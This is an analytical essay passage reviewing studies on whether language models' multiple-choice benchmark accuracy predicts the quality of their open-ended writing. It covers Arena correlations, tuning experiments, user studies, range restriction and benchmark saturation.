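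The published results also allow a cleaner test, because they include a separate score for the MMLU questions in the mix. Of the 44 chat models listed, 34 have Arena ratings. Across those 34, the Pearson correlation between MMLU accuracy and Arena rating works out at about 0.91. A straight line fitted to the data rises by about seven Elo points for each percentage point of accuracy. Here are seven of the models:

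| Model | Accuracy on MixEval's MMLU questions (%) | Arena rating | Rating predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 1287 | 1230 |
| Mistral Large | 80.2 | 1156 | 1192 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1258 | 1185 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 76.1 | 1178 | 1162 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9 | 1153 | 1131 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.4 | 1037 | 1038 |
| MPT-7B | 37.8 | 927 | 878 |

The line's typical error is about 36 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 55% between two models with the same predicted rating. The line is accurate enough to separate Llama 2 7B from Claude 3 Haiku, but not to rank Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those two differ by one percentage point in accuracy, and the less accurate model is 102 Elo points ahead.

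An earlier set of models gives a similar result. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists MMLU accuracy and Arena ratings for 19 chat models, from GPT-4 down to Dolly, a weak early chatbot. The correlation is about 0.95, and leaving out Dolly hardly changes it. The MMLU scores for the GPT and Claude models were reported by OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, so the testing methods varied.

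These two correlations are the best evidence that accuracy predicts writing quality, because they compare multiple-choice accuracy with people's votes on open-ended replies across a fair number of models. They are also consistent with the result Pombal and colleagues got by averaging scores on standard benchmarks. However, the models in all of these sets vary widely in ability, which helps raise the correlations.

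How well accuracy predicts Arena ratings also depends on the benchmark. Ni and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 for ten of 13 general benchmarks, but for only one of eight specialised ones. The correlation was only 0.37 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, and 0.78 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written answers. Selecting questions to match web queries raised the correlation for each of the ten benchmarks they examined, while mixing benchmarks in fixed proportions worked much less well. The researchers conclude that a test needs to cover a wide range of topics, and that difficulty probably matters too. However, they took the scores from public leaderboards, and the set of models shared with the Arena varied by benchmark, so some of these differences may reflect the models rather than the tests.

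Ni and colleagues also ran MixEval on the base versions of the chat models and found that the base and chat scores correlated at 0.95. They take this as a sign that people's preferences depend more on a model's original training than on its tuning. That doesn't follow, because both sets of scores measure accuracy and nobody voted on the base models' replies. A base model can have learned a fact and still write poorly about it, as LLaMA-13B's reply about bond purchases showed.

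### Common factors in benchmark scores

Other evidence comes from analysing many benchmarks at once. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains most of what is left, and so on. If the first component explains nearly all the variation, a model's score on one test predicts its scores on the rest well.

Ruan and colleagues applied this method to 77 base models and eight benchmarks. Six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, were multiple-choice. In the other two, the model wrote maths solutions or computer code that a program could check. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute,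 which supports the idea that a common cause raises all the scores together.

The components also predicted performance on tasks outside the original eight. Ruan and colleagues fitted a formula to weaker chat models, and it closely predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent on tasks that take many steps. The formula gave a lot of weight to HumanEval, the coding test, so part of its success came from a test that requires the model to write.

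Later studies with newer models also found one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In his wider collection of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, however, scores on HumanEval and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a correlation of only 0.04, possibly because recent models get nearly everything right on HumanEval, which leaves little variation to predict.

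Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has studied a broader mix of tasks. Its *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with medians of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore helps predict its rank on others, even those that test quite different skills. The group warns that including models from many years raises such correlations, because old and new models fall in a similar order on almost any test.

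In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captured about half of the variation in a dataset of 39 benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, had the largest weight in that component. Most of the other benchmarks with large weights require a model to write code, solve maths problems or play games. A multiple-choice test can evidently be a good indicator of how well models generate output, at least when a program can check that output.

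The general factor may largely reflect model size. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that gave 591 models twelve tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also examines whether the factor represents capability or size. It found that, among models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared and also correlated with the number of parameters. A factor that reflects size is still useful for choosing a model, provided that size also improves writing.

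Most of this evidence concerns exams, maths and code, so it shows that a is high in the formula above but provides little information about b. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring b. It tested 83 models on 67 datasets covering brainstorming, problem solving, science, stories, figurative language and humour. A panel of three LLM judges scored 24 of the datasets, with two of the three rating each set of replies, and the rest used their creators' own measures. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation across the six areas. This factor appeared in the judged datasets alone and in the formula-scored datasets alone, so the judges' shared tastes don't fully explain it.

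Creative ability, then, is quite general in these models. Its link with exam accuracy was weaker. Across the 57 models with MMLU-Pro scores, the rank correlation with overall creativity was 0.62, so ranking by MMLU-Pro would order roughly 72% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. If a is 0.9 for MMLU-Pro, b is about 0.7. Beaty and colleagues conclude that creativity is related to knowledge but separable from it. Creativity is only one aspect of good writing, and some of their tasks are closer to puzzles than to prose, so b could be higher or lower for everyday requests.

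How reliable these correlations will be in future depends on why they exist. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

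Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently didn't extend to maths. A rise in exam accuracy would indicate better writing in the deep world, however the developer achieved it, but in the contingent world a developer could train a model for the exam alone without improving its writing.

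## The case that accuracy misses generation quality

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue that multiple-choice exams shouldn't be the standard test of language models, partly because they don't require a model to write anything. They consider such exams suitable for testing reading comprehension and fact-checking, but object to using them to decide which model is best overall.

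### The argument from format

Asking a model to pick the best answer assumes that there is one. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a commonsense question that asks whether Ash, who made up for failing a test by retaking it, will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The answer key lists "accomplished", but people rated "proud" as the most plausible. In the study the question comes from, people rated a "wrong" option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. Questions about morals and culture have the same problem, and so would most questions about what makes a good letter or story.

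Answering a multiple-choice question means judging answers that someone else has supplied, even when one is clearly best. Balepur and colleagues call this validation, treat it as a separate skill from generation, and argue that people seldom need it. Multiple-choice questions make up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on Hugging Face's leaderboard. But the researchers estimate that users asked the model to evaluate or compare something in only 7.2% of requests in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. They conclude that more than 90% of requests probably call for generation, such as code, prose or explanations.

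The remaining objection is that these exams test only part of what a model knows. Bloom's Taxonomy ranks educational goals from recalling, understanding and applying knowledge up to analysing, evaluating and creating. Multiple-choice questions mostly test the lower levels, because good questions for the upper levels are hard to write. Education researchers have also found that students can choose the right option without fully understanding the subject, and that this shows when they have to answer in their own words. Balepur and colleagues therefore suggest either removing the options and checking a short written answer against the key, or keeping the options and making the model justify its choice.

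Some of these premises are conceptual and need no experiment. Choosing an option isn't writing, and a question with several defensible answers can't have a single correct one. Other premises are factual. The usage figures give a fairly clear picture of how often people ask for free text, but most of the evidence on how much understanding the exams test comes from students.

None of this shows that accuracy fails to predict writing quality. To show that, we would need scores for both skills on the same models, and they would have to show that the models that are good at picking answers are often not the ones that are good at writing. Balepur and colleagues come close to assuming this when they say that relying on multiple-choice tests obscures which models help users best. They draw a comparison with graduate admissions, where the use of multiple-choice exams is declining and the exams "cannot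 fully predict" success in graduate school. But few useful measures fully predict an outcome. An exam can also predict writing quality without testing writing, provided that both depend on the same general ability. For example, drivers don't have to read eye charts on the road, but someone who can't read one will probably miss road signs too.

Some evidence for this comes from human exams. In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) analysed the chemistry and US history Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. In both subjects, the written answers added little information to what the multiple-choice section provided. This is a good reply to the claim about knowledge, at least for students. It is weaker for language models, because developers can train a model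 solely for the exam, while few students learn a subject that way.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports each side in part. The study ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Multiple-choice tests and short-answer tests marked by exact match gave rankings that were hard to tell apart, so simply removing the options may not change a ranking much. But most of the tests in which an LLM judge scored free text formed a separate group. A multiple-choice test of refusing harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with tests in which a judge read the model's replies to such requests.

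In a regression, sharing a judged format was a much better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than measuring the same thing was. However, the judged benchmarks in this analysis appear to be mostly refusal tests. Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that safety ratings go against the general trend, so the judged benchmarks may form a separate group because of refusal and not writing.

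### The argument from training

If picking answers and writing depended on one ability, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, training that improved one would also improve the other. Developers have run this experiment many times, first by training models on collections of standard language-processing tasks. The best known collection is FLAN. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), researchers rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions, such as asking whether a film review is positive or negative. Tuning a 137-billion-parameter model on these instructions substantially improved its scores on kinds of task that they had left out of training. T0 is a similar collection with a different selection of datasets and different instruction styles.

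*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the full paper on InstructGPT, compared this kind of tuning with OpenAI's own. The researchers tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. For each, they kept the saved version that scored highest with a model trained to predict labellers' preferences, which should have helped the FLAN and T0 models in the comparison. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's replies to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time (each ±4 points). On a seven-point quality scale, the FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about the same as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

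The researchers gave two reasons. First, standard datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to make the inputs in such datasets as varied as those of real users.

The test favored InstructGPT because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, as did many of its training prompts, although the researchers made sure that no customer contributed to both. InstructGPT's training also initially lowered its scores on several standard datasets below GPT-3's, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training reduced these losses. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but still scored lower on two reading-comprehension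 tests and on translation.

A later experiment provides accuracy and writing scores for the same models. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned copies of LLaMA-13B on 12 datasets and two mixtures of them. They measured each copy's accuracy on MMLU. They also had GPT-4 compare its replies to 805 open-ended instructions with those of Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. Here are seven of the copies:

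| Tuning data | Source of the replies in the data | MMLU accuracy (%) | Win rate against Davinci-003 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2 | Standard datasets | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| SuperNI | Standard datasets | 49.7 | 4.2 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot conversations that users shared | 49.3 | 70.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| Dolly | People | 45.6 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | People | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 30.4 | 5.0 |

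Accuracy was almost no help in predicting which of the 14 copies GPT-4 would prefer. The FLAN copy had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. The ShareGPT copy was about one point less accurate but won 22 times as often. Across all 14 copies, the correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. Without the Self-Instruct copy, the correlation falls to 0.12.

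The reverse case comes from attempts to copy ChatGPT. In 2023, several groups tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of such replies. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better about 70% of the time.

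The researchers then ran three standard benchmarks: the multiple-choice test MMLU, the coding test HumanEval, and Natural Questions, in which models write short factual answers. On all three, models tuned on this broad mix of ChatGPT replies did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, tuning reduced LLaMA-13B's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

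The models mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily tuned model did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT used one 83% of the time. The share of replies with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example from Gudibande and colleagues, a technical question about two machine-learning methods, the imitation model's answer has the same overview, list of differences and summary as ChatGPT's, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate.

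The FLAN and imitation results together show that a change in either accuracy or writing quality doesn't guarantee a change in the other. Imitation training improved models' writing, as raters saw it, without improving their accuracy. A more accurate model can also write worse than a less accurate one. The FLAN copy of LLaMA was seven points more accurate than the Open Assistant copy, but GPT-4 judged its replies to be far worse.

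These experiments disagree on one point. Wang and colleagues found that tuning on ShareGPT raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU accuracy from 42.3% to 49.3%, while Gudibande and colleagues, who used similar data, found no gain. This may be because Gudibande's team put five solved examples before each question and Wang's team put none. Without examples, tuning could raise the score just by teaching the model the exam format.

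### How defenders can answer the training results

Each of these comparisons used one base model and varied its tuning, or compared the model before and after tuning. Accuracy tracks judged quality much more closely when the tuning stays the same and the base model changes. Wang and colleagues tuned eight base models on their largest mixture of datasets: four sizes of LLaMA, two of Llama 2, and two weaker models. Their MMLU accuracy ranged from 33% to 59% and their win rates from 24% to 64%, and the correlation between the two works out at 0.95. Gudibande and colleagues also found that larger base models improved both benchmark scores and ratings, while additional imitation data improved neither. Accuracy can therefore be a good guide to how good the base model is, even if it is a poor guide to the quality of the tuning.

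Defenders can also question the measures of writing. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's replies. The replies in ShareGPT are more than ten times as long as those in FLAN, so a judge that favours long replies would strongly prefer the copy trained on ShareGPT, whatever its replies contained. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences may hide differences in what models can do, though they don't believe it was judging only by word count.

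Their test with human raters gives some support to this suspicion. Eighteen researchers and students judged each reply on its own, counting it as acceptable if it answered the request, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. GPT-4 preferred a seven-billion-parameter model, whose tuning data included replies from OpenAI's models, to a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on data written by people. The raters, however, found more of the large model's replies acceptable. The large model also had higher MMLU accuracy, at 60% against 45%, so in this case accuracy matched the raters' judgments better than GPT-4's preferences did.

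Similarly, the imitation models misled the crowd workers. GPT-4 did no better, since its ratings showed the same trends. MMLU and Natural Questions scores correctly indicated that the models knew no more than before. If correctness is the part of quality that matters most, the imitation study is a reason to trust accuracy more and ratings less. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports something similar among people who worked with a model themselves. How much their opinion of the model changed depended on whether it had met their expectations (standardised effects of 0.47 and 0.50 on two questionnaires), but not detectably on the quality of the resulting work (−0.01 and 0.11).

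This reply is only partly right, because the base models often failed to follow instructions, while the imitation models stayed on task. Although the raters missed the factual errors, they were responding to a real improvement in writing that the benchmarks did not measure.

### What happens when people use the models

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether a model's exam scores predict how well people do with its help. They used 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral judgments, and two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the main study, they randomly assigned each of 650 online workers to a subject and a model. The workers could ask the chatbot anything before choosing an option, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer.

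The usual way of running MMLU, in which the model outputs a single letter after five examples, predicted these results poorly. Its accuracy differed from the users' by an average of 21 percentage points across the ten combinations of model and subject. When the researchers let the models reply freely to the same questions and then extracted the answer, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the error therefore came not from users but from a scoring method that gave the model no room to work through a maths problem.

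The stronger model's advantage also shrank when people used the models. Working alone and giving free-text answers, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, GPT-4o users were nine points more accurate than Llama users. Among people who first tried each question alone, the gap was five points. Across individual questions, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the users' accuracy was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if users had got the same results as the models did alone.

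Chang and colleagues looked for the cause in conversations where something had clearly gone wrong. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts by itself, but on which a user working with it chose a wrong option. Then they had another copy of GPT-4o read the conversations and classify what had happened:

| The model's answer in the conversation | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama 3.1 8B (116 conversations) |
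|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the user chose another option | 36% | 23% |
| Wrong | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

The first row shows the part of the shortfall due to users alone, who saw the right answer but didn't use it, perhaps because they trusted their own or weren't paying attention. In the other conversations the text itself was at fault, but users often contributed to the problem. In 69% of the GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the Llama ones, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the exam question. Many users asked a related but ambiguous question, for example one that left out a number the problem required.

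Whether to blame the model for these failures depends on what we count as good writing. A tutor who received half a maths problem would ask for the other half, and a helpful model should do the same. An exam that always supplies the complete question can't test for this. However, *ChatBench* measures only whether people ended up with the right option, not whether the replies were well written, and it doesn't cover requests for a story or a letter.

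Some users also improved results, reaching the correct answer on questions that a model nearly always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that the users' way of asking helped. In others, users noticed the model's mistake, particularly with Llama. This partly explains why the gap between the two models narrowed.

Defenders can point out that the model with the higher exam score still came out ahead, though this doesn't always happen. In the five tasks of *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), an earlier study of the same kind, the model that did worst on its own sometimes matched or beat the others when people used it. But *The RealHumanEval* (2024), a study of 243 people programming with the help of seven models, found that better benchmark scores did lead to higher productivity, though not in proportion.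 Those benchmarks tested writing code rather than picking options, so this is evidence for automatic tests in general. The programmers' preferences among the models had no correlation with how well they performed, so asking them would have been a worse way to choose a model than looking at its scores.

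## How the answer changes with the set of models compared

Accuracy can look like a good or a poor predictor of writing quality, depending on which models a researcher compares. Results published by Zheng and colleagues in 2023 show how large the difference can be. They tested ten models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Eight of the ten were versions of LLaMA: two untuned base models, two Alpacas, and four Vicunas that the team had tuned on different amounts of conversation data.

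| Model | Tuning data (tokens) | MMLU accuracy (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B (selected) | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B (single) | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B (all) | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B (all) | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
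| GPT-3.5 | not given | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | not given | 86.4 | 8.99 |

MMLU accuracy rises by 11.8 points from LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B, but the MT-Bench score falls by 0.13. The larger Alpaca is 8 points more accurate than the smaller one but scores no higher on MT-Bench. Vicuna-7B (selected), tuned on only 3,000 conversations, is 2.1 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B, and its MT-Bench score is 3.21 higher. Among these eight models, the kind of tuning almost determines the MT-Bench score. The base models score a little under 3, the Alpacas about 4.5 and the Vicunas about 6.

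Zheng and colleagues don't give a correlation between the two tests, but their table is enough to calculate one. For the eight LLaMA models, Pearson's r is about 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.84. Adding GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raises it to about 0.78, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.95. Spearman's coefficient rises from 0.38 to 0.68.

Two models can move r this far because they are well above the average on both tests, and the formula multiplies each model's distances from the two averages. GPT-4 is 36 points above the average accuracy of the ten models and 3.4 points above their average MT-Bench score. Its product is 54% of the formula's numerator, and GPT-3.5's is another 20%. The eight LLaMA models together contribute about a quarter. Adding the GPT models doesn't change how those eight compare with each other, so the higher correlation wouldn't help someone choose among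 them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also differ from the others in size, training data and tuning, any of which could have made their replies better.

The choice of test matters as well. The team also ran TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common falsehoods, on the eight LLaMA models. Its correlation with MT-Bench is 0.89, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.98. Tuning on those 3,000 conversations raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score from 0.22 to 0.32, a much larger relative change than on MMLU. With eight models this could be chance, but a weak result for MMLU doesn't carry over to every multiple-choice test.

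### Range restriction

A correlation usually shrinks when the things being compared are more alike, an effect statisticians call range restriction. To estimate the size of the drop, suppose that writing scores rise along a straight line with accuracy, and that individual models scatter around the line by the same amount at every level of accuracy. If the correlation is r across a set of models with widely varying accuracy, the line accounts for r² of the variance in writing scores, and the scatter accounts for the remaining 1 − r².

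Now keep only models from a narrow band of accuracy, and let u be the standard deviation of accuracy in the band divided by its standard deviation in the wide set. The line's contribution shrinks to r²u², while the scatter stays the same. The correlation within the band is therefore

r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If r is 0.9, the line accounts for 81% of the variance and scatter for the other 19%. If the band is a quarter as wide (u = 0.25), the line's contribution falls to about 5% of the original variance while the scatter stays at 19%, so r′ is about 0.46. An extra point of accuracy still predicts the same improvement in writing, but the models differ by too few points for the predicted differences to stand out from the scatter.

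In the 2023 table, the standard deviation of MMLU accuracy is 5.8 points for the eight LLaMA models and 15.8 for all ten models, so u, the ratio of the two, is 0.37. Given the correlation of 0.78 across all ten, the formula predicts 0.42 among the eight. The actual correlation is close to that, at 0.33, so the narrower range of accuracy could explain most of the drop.

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, give an example with more models, although their predictor isn't accuracy. They had 24 models judge pairs of replies and measured how consistently each one favoured the same system in repeated comparisons. This consistency correlated at 0.91 with the judging model's own Chatbot Arena rating. When they divided the models into three clusters by performance, the correlation was 0.74 in the lowest cluster, 0.76 in the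 middle and 0.12 in the highest. They attribute part of the drop to the small size of the clusters, but they also accept that the measure can't rank the best models.

### Leading models on older tests

The leading models now score within a very narrow range on older multiple-choice tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score for them. It cautions that developers may leave out a test for reasons other than this narrow range, such as cost or marketing.

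*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gives exact scores for 31 models on 1,000 questions from ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science. Twenty-three of them scored between 95.2% and 98.1%. The sampling error on such a score is about one point either way, so much of the order within this group is uncertain. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the questions, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by less than a point, but it dropped from 10th place to 19th. GLM-4.5 Air gained 1.2 points and rose from 22nd to 12th.

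The standard deviation of ARC accuracy is 5.0 points across all 31 models but only 0.9 among the top 23, so u is 0.18. Even if ARC accuracy correlated with writing quality at 0.9 across all 31, the formula would give a correlation of only about 0.35 among the top 23.

A different way of marking the same questions may recover some of the lost information. In one scheme from *Check The Scoreboard*, a model that answers wrongly is told so and tries again, earning less credit with each attempt. On ARC, agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the GPT and open-weight models in the study was 0.79 for ordinary accuracy, 0.86 when models could try again, and 0.89 when they reviewed their first answer once. The researchers think users value a model's ability to correct itself. The advantage over ordinary accuracy was smaller for creative writing requests than for technical ones, as one would expect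 if self-correction mostly helps with questions that have a right answer.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied the bunching of top scores across 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet observed. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

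R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an S of at least 0.7.

That count of 29 is loose because it depends on an unusual choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root when they calculated the uncertainty. For example, if the best model scored 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a hypothetical test of 10,000 questions, this method would treat it as a test of 100 questions. The uncertainty would then be about four points and S would be 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If all 10,000 questions were counted, the uncertainty would be 0.4 points and S would be practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label, although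 the order of the benchmarks changed little.

Replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones doesn't seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed options and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the same index to seven writing benchmarks and found high saturation on six. Most of the six had top scores well below the maximum, while the saturated maths benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar suggests that writing has a lower ceiling because the best answer depends partly on readers' tastes, which no prompt fully specifies.

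However, the index assumes scores that behave like a percentage of correct answers, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that judges' scores need a different estimate of uncertainty. The top scores may also be low just because the judges are strict. Still, if the leading models score nearly the same as each other on both writing and accuracy, errors in both measures will hide any remaining relationship.

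### Accuracy and preference in 2025 and 2026

Few sources put accuracy and human preference side by side for the newest models. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *LivingArena*, do so for six, using published scores on MMLU-Pro and Chatbot Arena scores from June 10, 2026:

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Chatbot Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 1492 |
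| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 1498 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 91.5 | 1457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 1471 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (preview) | 85.2 | 1434 |

Across the six models, the correlation between accuracy and preference is 0.78, similar to the figure for the ten models of 2023. But it depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which comes last on both measures. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.40. With all six, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.97, so we can't tell from these models whether accuracy still predicts preference among the top models.

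The six models are also close in user preference. Their Arena scores span 64 points, which means users would be expected to prefer the best model to the worst in 59% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but users would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to it in 53% of comparisons.

Another result from the same study is less favourable to accuracy. Chen and colleagues had ten models write questions for each other, each with a checkable answer, and a panel of three other models threw out faulty questions. The models wrote their answers instead of picking an option, so this is a different kind of accuracy. Across the ten models, it correlates with Arena scores at 0.51. Without GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only models with accuracy below 70%, the correlation is −0.47 (interval −0.88 to 0.35). Much of this reversal comes from the Claude models, which Arena users rated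 highly but which answered fewer of these questions correctly than most of the others. The result shows how much the correlation can depend on two weak models, but eight models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and they didn't all face the same questions, since each questioner looked for its opponent's weaknesses.

*RSI Arena* (2026) had people compare replies from ten models and correlated the resulting ratings with benchmark scores. The rank correlation was 0.77 for GPQA, a science test, but 0.10 for AIME 2026 and −0.30 for HMMT, two maths competitions in which a model has to produce the answer itself. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 in size to be distinguishable from chance, and of these three only GPQA's does. WildBench, where an LLM judge scores free text, reached 0.95. GPQA may predict the ratings nearly as well or far worse, because the 95% interval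 for its correlation runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

The researchers suggest that the results in maths were poor because a model can raise its benchmark score by reasoning at length and then giving a short final answer, which people may dislike. The three models that people rated lowest often replied briefly. One model got the top AIME score this way but gave users short or forced answers, so training for a benchmark can make replies worse.

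Accuracy predicts writing scores better in several other recent comparisons. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) compared MMLU-Pro with three measures of creative writing. The correlation was 0.87 with Chatbot Arena ratings for creative requests and 0.77 with EQ-Bench, which has 32 prompts on subjects such as humour and romance. It was only 0.47 with a benchmark by Mazur in which each short story must include certain characters, objects and motives. The weaker correlation with Mazur's benchmark is a little surprising, given how definite its requirements are. Voters may be responding to general ability, while the story test measures a narrower skill.

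The link also appears outside English. For the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), annotators compared anonymous replies from tuned models available in March 2025. Their ratings correlated at 0.86 with scores on Estonian exams and at 0.80 with scores on a word-definition test. The models again varied widely, from Gemma 2 9B, which the annotators rated lowest, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

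The correlation between accuracy and writing quality isn't always weaker among stronger models. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) found a moderate correlation between scores on medical multiple-choice tests and Chatbot Arena ratings, considerably stronger among medium-sized models than among small ones. The researchers suspect that Arena users reward fluent, well-organised replies even when the medical content is imprecise, though this doesn't explain why the correlation differed by model size. Range restriction depends on how much the models in a group differ, and large models can differ from one another more than small ones do.

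### Whether performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is drawing apart

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, exam scores will become a less and less reliable guide to how well a model does the work users want from it.

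Their evidence comes from a demanding open-ended task in which leading AI agents attempted research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers. A paper can fail because the idea was poor or the experiments were unsound, even if it is clearly written. The result is therefore better evidence of how well agents carry out long projects than of how well they answer a request for advice or a story.

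The results from *RSI Arena* fit the claim better, since the maths competitions have easily checked answers and scores on them didn't predict what people preferred. Majumdar's comparison fits it too, with maths scores near the maximum and writing scores well below it. However, a judge's 80 out of 100 for a story and 80% accuracy in maths are different quantities, so the gap between the maths and writing scores doesn't measure how far writing lags behind.

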